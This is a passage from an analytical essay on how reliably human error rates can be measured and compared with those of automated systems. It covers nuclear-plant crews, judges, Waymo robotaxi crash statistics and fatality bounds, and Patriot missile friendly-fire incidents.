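A probability can't be greater than 1, so SPAR-H corrects the result when at least three conditions are bad:

*p* = *p*₀ × *F* / (*p*₀ × (*F* − 1) + 1)

where *p*₀ is the nominal probability and *F* is the product of the factors. In the example *F* is 200 and *p* is about 0.67, so the crew would probably get it wrong. Better instruments would reduce *F* to 20. With only two bad conditions left the correction no longer applies, and *p* is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. An engineer can therefore use the method to decide what to improve, even if the probabilities are rough.

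An international study compared predictions of human error with the performance of 14 real crews, who dealt with simulated accidents at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts had made the predictions using 13 methods or variants. The teams' error probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. They were better at saying which tasks would be hard than at explaining what would go wrong.

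The differences could have come from the methods or from the people using them, so in a follow-up study at an American plant's simulator, several teams applied the same methods to the same tasks. Analysts who used the same method still disagreed, partly because they judged the conditions differently. For example, one analyst may rate stress as "high" and another as "nominal", which in SPAR-H is enough to double the estimated probability of error.

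The simulator studies had too few crews to test the smallest error probabilities. If all 14 crews in Halden performed a task correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence. The American study had only four crews, which raises that limit to 53%. A claim that operators fail once in a thousand attempts therefore rests mostly on expert judgement and on records of easier work.

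### Soldiers

Estimates of *friendly fire*, in which soldiers hit their own side, were unreliable for decades, even though armies count their own dead carefully. Military writers repeated a figure of about 2% of casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24%. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed earlier wars in 1993 and concluded that the 2% figure was much too low. Doctors who examined the dead from particular campaigns had usually attributed between 10% and 20% of the deaths to friendly fire.

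The share of casualties caused by friendly fire depends partly on how many soldiers the enemy kills, so even an accurate figure doesn't show how often soldiers make mistakes. In 1991, Iraqi forces killed 113 Americans in battle and friendly fire killed 35, or 24% of the total. If Iraqi forces had killed 1,715, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 2% of the total. To calculate an error rate, researchers would have to divide the number of mistakes by the number of times soldiers decided whether to fire, and nobody counts the times they decided not to.

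Wrongful attacks on civilians are harder still to count, because the people who know about them may keep quiet. The Army survey that Arkin used covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, which suggests that official records leave out many such cases. The survey was anonymous, which probably encouraged honesty, but respondents reported only whether they had ever mistreated civilians, not how often or in how many encounters. Their answers therefore cannot be turned into an error rate to compare with a weapon's. The one in ten who admitted to mistreatment also included people who had damaged property unnecessarily, so that figure is a poor measure of unlawful killing.

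### Judges and underwriters

Courts and insurers keep detailed files, but these rarely show which decisions were wrong. Researchers can at least give the same cases to many professionals and measure how much they disagree. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a *noise audit*.

In one study from 1981, 208 American federal judges read 16 hypothetical cases. They unanimously chose prison in only three. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. The variation had two sources of about equal size. Some judges were harsher than others overall, and judges also differed in which defendants they treated harshly. If each source alone has a standard deviation of 2.4 years, together they give

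√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years

Asking harsh judges to be more lenient would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

Kahneman and colleagues also describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. For example, one underwriter might set a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700.

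Hypothetical cases may exaggerate the disagreement, since a judge who reads a short summary has to imagine the rest. Researchers can check this using real cases that a court assigns to judges at random, because each judge should then receive a similar mixture. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this method in 1999 to study American federal courts before and after strict sentencing guidelines took effect. The expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% to 11%, or from 4.9 months to 3.9. These differences are much smaller than in the hypothetical cases, but averages don't show how much judges disagree about individual defendants. For example, two judges who each send half their defendants to prison have the same average, even if they would disagree about every defendant.

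A more famous finding about judges is less secure. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners whose cases came up at the start of a session succeeded about 65% of the time. The success rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat. Many people concluded that judges deny parole when they are hungry or tired.

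Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to succeed, tended to come last in a session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly quick refusals for the end. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the decline without any effect of hunger. The effect is also suspiciously large. If hunger could reduce the success rate from 65% to almost nothing, similar collapses should be obvious every day before lunch in hospitals and schools. Fatigue may still influence judges, but this study is poor evidence of how much.

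### Which human rates are firm enough to use

A human error rate is reliable when the error is common, someone is required to record it, and someone else counts the activity that produced it. Deaths per mile on American roads meet all three conditions. Minor crashes are common, but drivers often do not report them. Noise audits measure disagreement among professionals well, but they usually cannot measure a bias the professionals share, because there is usually no correct criminal sentence or insurance premium to compare with. Control-room crews' errors in real emergencies are too rare to give a reliable rate. Whether soldiers' wrongful attacks are common or rare is unknown, because neither the attacks nor the occasions for them are reliably recorded.

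The same difficulty affects Scharre's best example of human judgement. Petrov faced one false warning of a nuclear attack and made the right decision. With 95% confidence, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

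## What the crash records of driverless cars show

The figures for human drivers are reliable for deaths but not for minor crashes. Driverless cars have reliable figures for minor crashes because companies have had to report even small bumps, but the cars have been in so few fatal crashes that their death rate is hard to estimate.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Other American robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

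### Making the two counts comparable

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025, the rule covered even trivial contacts. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report far less. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

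Raw crash counts therefore make human drivers look safer than they are, and the counts change whenever the reporting rules change. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop is probably due to the higher reporting threshold NHTSA introduced in 2025.

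Waymo avoids most of this problem by comparing only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports in the counties where it operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo also weights the human rate by how much its cars drive in each part of a city.

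For injury crashes, it then corrects for the ones that nobody reported:

corrected rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the unreported share. With *u* at 0.32, the human rate rises by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly better than they are.

Comparisons can also mislead if they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but its crash rate looks twice as high when compared with one crash per 200 miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.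 Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the mileage data for humans are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison overstates their relative risk. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the results don't show how safely the cars drive in it.

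### Waymo's results

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| an airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| an airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

At the first row's benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 over 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 55 fewer, so its cars must have had two or three. The unrounded percentage reduction, 94.8%, implies three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

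With only three crashes, luck could have affected the count considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the human figure is right, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is very large even at the low end.

The second row depends on the correction for unreported crashes, which is a national estimate and may not be accurate for these cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

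Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and hurt pedestrians in seven crashes instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes.

Other people may now cause most of the crashes involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. Waymo's crash rates include all such crashes, regardless of who was to blame.

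When the Waymo did contribute, it had usually stopped in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash, both because it happened on a freeway and because neither vehicle appears to have touched the Waymo. Police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so the contact rule applies equally to human drivers. But it excludes more of the harm Waymos cause, because their typical mistake is to stop where other drivers don't expect it.

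### A count by the insurers' institute

Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, although other researchers can reproduce them from public data. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that people don't report. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed the robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't have reported.

Three researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving or there was no real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Two of the three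 had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't.

Of the crashes, 159 were judged at least possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymos with no human driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

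Their judgements were subjective, but if police contact is the test, they probably counted too many of Waymo's crashes rather than too few. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases (which they counted against the cars) and 16% of the rest.

The results for individual cities look much less like Waymo's own.

| City | All reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
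|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | 84% lower |

Austin can be left out because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there by the end of 2024. It had two reportable crashes over that distance, about as many as one would expect of human drivers.

For the San Francisco area, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6 without its correction for unreported crashes, and most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the choice of streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice seems better in principle, since people who drive downtown face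 the same hazards as its cars. But it relies on a statistical model, so it is reassuring that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is still 76% lower than Teoh and colleagues' cruder benchmark.

For injury crashes in all four cities together, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the underlying figures are very different. Waymo counts even alleged minor injuries, so its figures are more than twice as high as theirs, both for its own cars (0.67 against 0.28) and for human drivers (3.77 against 1.49).

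The 68% figure is lower mainly because it includes crashes that injured nobody. Many of these happen when someone runs into the back of a Waymo, which is hard for the Waymo to prevent. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40% less often than they did with human-driven vehicles, and that difference might be due to chance.

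### Which crashes driverless cars have

A researcher who doesn't know the mileage can still ask what kinds of crash a fleet has. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did this for every company that reports to NHTSA, using a language model to sort the companies' descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

Crashes in which a single vehicle hits something or leaves the road made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The driverless share was between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang included. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, it was between 23% and 46% of the human share. The second finding is less certain because NHTSA's data don't allow a direct check of how accurately the model identified such turns.

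In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers as a group, the ratio is one to one. Braking for no reason could also lower the automated car's ratio, because more vehicles would run into it. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Teoh and colleagues' rates show that other vehicles ran into Waymos no more often per mile than into human-driven cars, and probably less often.

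Jang also found a reason to be careful with the crash descriptions, which the companies write. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had done the striking, but the language model reached the same conclusion from the description in only seven. The model tended to follow the companies' framing. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of text to decide which vehicle had struck the other, so the framing may have influenced them too. Jang's one-in-eight ratio is stronger evidence because it comes from the points of contact.

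Injury figures for robotaxis are harder to interpret because the cars often drive with nobody inside, for example on the way to collect a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure in a crash. In Jang's sample, 52% of the driverless cars that crashed were empty.

| Crashes compared | Share in which someone was injured |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 66% |
| All driverless cars | 28% |
| Driverless cars with passengers | 44% |
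| Empty driverless cars | 14% |

The gap between people and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points, but it shrinks to 21.8 when the cars have passengers, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. Most of Waymo's advantage in injuries per mile comes from having fewer crashes, so the 42% figure doesn't apply to that advantage. Empty seats also can't explain why Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians.

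Whether to correct for empty seats depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi should correct for them, because their seat won't be empty. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis might not, because it benefits when a crash hurts nobody, even if that is only because the car was empty. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, empty journeys also add traffic. If a fleet drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, its crash rate per mile with a passenger is twice its rate per mile driven.

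### The problem of deaths

Nidhi Kalra, who helped to build RAND's model of early deployment, had shown with Susan Paddock in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how hard it is to measure a death rate by driving. If a fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of having none in *m* miles is

e^(−λ*m*)

If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−λ*m*), which falls to 5% when λ*m* is 3.0. So if a fleet drives *m* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3.0 ÷ *m*. Using the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.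 Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, mostly as a commercial service, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, and each one raises the bound.

| Fatal crashes | Divide by the miles driven | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
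| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.9 |

Two fatal crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Tesla going 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in a car that then bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and landing in the road. A third death came after the period covered by the mileage count, in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three. The number of deaths may have risen since, because a November crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left someone with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026,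 *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

The national death rate, about 1.0 to 1.1 per 100 million miles, is in the wrong units to compare with driverless cars' crash records because it counts deaths rather than drivers in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two drivers in a fatal crash. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each driver separately.

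At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars were in two, so the best estimate is a reduction of about two-thirds. But the upper bound of 2.3 is just above the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the evidence falls slightly short of the usual 95% standard. With the Dallas crash included, Waymo would need about 350 million miles without a fourth fatal crash to meet that standard.

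Leaving out crashes that were not Waymo's fault would reduce its count to zero and the bound to 1.1. A fair comparison would then also leave out crashes that were not the human driver's fault. If half of the drivers in fatal crashes were blameless, the human rate would also be 1.1, and the result would be just as close.

Koopman has argued that nobody can yet say that robotaxis save lives, because fatal crashes may have different causes from ordinary ones, and a fleet can be good at avoiding ordinary crashes without being good at avoiding fatal ones. Waymo's three serious crashes give this some support. According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, two of the three were fatal, compared with roughly one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have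 also fallen by 95%.

Piper relies on serious crashes, where the difference between driverless cars and human drivers is far too large to be luck, and regards further doubt as an excuse for delay. The deaths so far also somewhat favour Piper's view. A fleet 80% safer than human drivers would be about five times as likely to have exactly two fatal crashes as a fleet that was no safer.

Piper has the better argument for a city deciding whether to let Waymo's present service continue on the same streets. Even if Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes as often as human drivers, they would still injure far fewer people. Koopman's caution matters more for broader claims, such as that Waymo has already saved a particular number of lives or that its record will hold elsewhere. Jang (2026) says in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that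 each software release can change the risk, so the 271.3 million miles combine the records of many slightly different versions of the software.

### Which human driver to compare with

All these comparisons are between driverless cars and the average driver. Waymo defends this as the way to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is reasonable if a robotaxi replaces a typical driver, but it is a low standard for a machine because the average includes drunk drivers.

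A stricter comparison would be with drivers who are sober and watching the road. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test its cars in simulation, but it can't calculate an actual crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. As a rough example, suppose impaired and distracted drivers account for 10% of miles and 50% of serious crashes. The other drivers would then have 56% of the average crash rate (0.5 ÷ 0.9), and Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 91%. But if the same proportions held for fatal crashes, attentive drivers would have been in about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo's two would not be evidence of an improvement.

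Equipment that any car could have, such as automatic braking, explains very little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Jang reports on a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for damaged property and two for injuries. Those rates were 88% and 92% below those of drivers in general, and 86% and 90% below those of drivers in the newest cars, which have automatic braking and other aids.

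The comparison with professional drivers led to a public dispute in New York, where driverless taxis are still illegal. In July 2026 a Hunter College research programme led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz published a report with the campaign group Open Plans. The report found that Waymos had fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but that the Waymos' rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times as high.

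The second figure came from three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 crashes by New York drivers in 1.75 billion miles. One of the three Waymo crashes was the San Francisco crash in which the Tesla was going 98 miles an hour. Without it, the two rates would have been about the same, although a fair count would also have to leave out any New York crashes caused by another driver's speeding. City Journal pointed out that the report's margins of error for the two rates overlapped.

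The researchers retracted their analysis after Waymo found serious flaws in it. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the revised version found Waymos had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury. If Waymo's rate stayed the same between the two versions, the researchers' figure for New York drivers must have risen more than tenfold, so the main error would have been in the human crash rate.

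Even the corrected comparison involves drivers on different streets, since Waymo carries no passengers in New York. It is also unclear whether professional drivers are safer than other drivers. The original report found that Uber and Lyft drivers crashed slightly more often than other New Yorkers, and yellow cab drivers crashed even more often.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. A car slightly safer than the average driver could meet the second aim but not the first, because the average includes drunk drivers.

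The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for each type of vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car has nobody in that role, a licensed operator has its own duties. The government can fine companies and suspend or withdraw their authorisations. An injured person doesn't need to prove which company was at fault, because under a 2018 Act the car's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was to blame.

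The "careful and competent" standard resembles the test British courts use for careless driving. They apply that test to what a driver did on a particular occasion, so a good overall record is no defence. Judging Waymo this way would draw attention to several incidents that hardly affect its crash rate.

### What a careful driver would not have done

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. About 20 such incidents had happened in Austin. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may step out from behind them. A driver who fails to stop usually harms no one, so crash statistics are a slow way to discover that a fleet is breaking the rule.

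On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had only minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact (AutoSpies, *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*). It estimated that a human driver would have reacted later and hit the child at about 14 miles an hour (the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*).

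A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, even if Waymo is right about the reaction. A car's stopping distance depends on the square of its speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, just under 16², so a car that braked equally hard from the same point at just under 16 miles an hour could have stopped before it reached the child. NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo was cautious enough for a school area, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a double-parked car blocked the view.

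The freeway incidents are more serious for Waymo because they continued after it tried to fix the problem. In April and May 2026, some of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions in the construction zones. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

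In early December, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reported two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for 11 incidents in closed lanes since the start of October. The other followed a crash in May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled, but when other traffic blocked its view of the officer, it drove on and hit another vehicle.

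The 11 incidents matter even though they injured no one and Waymo estimates that it has avoided 841 injury crashes. That estimate covers only ordinary streets. On freeways, speeds are higher, and people working in a closed lane depend on every driver keeping out of it. Three cars entering the same site also suggests a fault shared by the whole fleet, which could have killed several people in one night. Near misses are some of the only evidence available about such accidents before they happen.

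California banned Waymo from the roads where the fault was dangerous but let it continue on city streets, where there is strong evidence that its cars prevent injuries. This avoids much of the difficulty of punishing a whole fleet for one fault.

### Companies that publish no mileage

Much less is known about other companies' cars. Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that count can't be compared with Waymo's record without knowing how many miles Zoox's cars drove. If they drove one million miles, their crash rate would be about three times Waymo's current rate for crashes of all kinds. If they drove ten million, it would be less than a third of Waymo's. Tesla's robotaxis present the same problem, and Waymo's record is a poor guide to theirs because they don't use lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo relies on.

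In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 were at least possibly reportable to the police, compared with 64 of Waymo's. Without public figures for Cruise's mileage, they couldn't say which fleet had crashed more often per mile, and regulators couldn't use public data to tell whether Cruise was worse than Waymo or human drivers.

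IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company report its mileage by month and place. Waymo supports better reporting, and an industry association has proposed a national database, but legislation in Congress has stalled, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Until companies have to publish these figures, a city that receives an application from any company except Waymo must rely largely on what that company chooses to disclose.

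## What is known about errors by automated weapons and targeting systems

If a regulator ordered Zoox or Tesla to publish its mileage, outsiders could calculate a crash rate, but a similar order would not produce an error rate for weapons. Armies keep most engagements secret, so outsiders don't know how often a system attacked, or how often it could have attacked and didn't. People also dispute which attacks were errors. By late September 2026, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility for hitting an Iranian school in February.

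Even an accurate error rate would soon be out of date, because enemies look for ways to fool the system. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines got past software trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The best remaining evidence is a handful of accidents that investigators have examined closely, which can show how errors happen but not how often.

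### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. Its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is unusually public. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. The additional incident seems to be one in which an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after finding that its radar had locked onto the plane. Nobody was hurt.

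Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, citing a Pentagon advisory panel, reports that aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Between 18% and 25% of Patriot's engagements were therefore mistakes, which is the figure an officer would want when deciding whether to believe an alarm. A pilot would want the rate per sortie, which was only about one friendly aircraft destroyed per 20,000.

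The two figures differ so much because enemy missiles were rare. Suppose a battery recognises every enemy missile and mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. With nine attacks and 41,000 sorties, it raises nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are false. With 900 attacks and the same number of sorties, less than half a per cent would be false. The Army had expected heavy missile attacks, and Brookings reports that crews who had learned to trust the system for such a war were unable to question it in a war with few.

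In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in a lower and much busier part of the sky, where misidentification is more likely.

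On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. When the aircraft began to descend just before 3 a.m., the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and they fired after receiving no answer.

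The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributing factors, five of which concern the battery. The computer's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide and was so broad that a descending jet fitted it. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew less than other batteries about what was flying nearby. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

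The Tornado's encrypted transponder should still have replied, but it had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew. The crew had procedures for flying without a transponder, but could follow them only if they knew theirs had failed. The inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the shot. Holding fire would probably have prevented it too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

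The American investigation put more of the blame on the British equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed their rules. Both findings can be true, but a system that kills two people because one transponder fails has too few safeguards. The accident is also hard to call simply a human or a machine error, because the crew did what the Army had taught them and the computer correctly applied a bad rule. The British inquiry listed "autonomous" operation as a cause, but this meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

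In the second case, it is less clear whether anyone decided to fire. After the Tornado was destroyed, commanders put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look at each target, but left the batteries in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died.

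Brookings cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study that gives a different account, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it. The remedy depends on which account is right. Better training might have helped if the operator approved the shot. But if Hawley is right, the extra safeguard itself caused the accident, because the officer had forgotten, or never knew, what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

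Much of this was foreseeable. Ding reports that tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to the crews' training. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. Brookings notes that by 2020, the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. Crews could still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically did. The aircraft rule would not have helped the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

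Patriot's deadliest failure was a missile it didn't intercept. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, with a rounding error of about 0.000000095 seconds in each. After 100 hours of continuous running, the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. Ding reports that specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but didn't hurry because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The two shootdowns in 2003 killed three people, so counting only wrongful shots would leave out most of the deaths.

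### USS Vincennes

The 1988 destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 appears to be a much clearer case of human error. The American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

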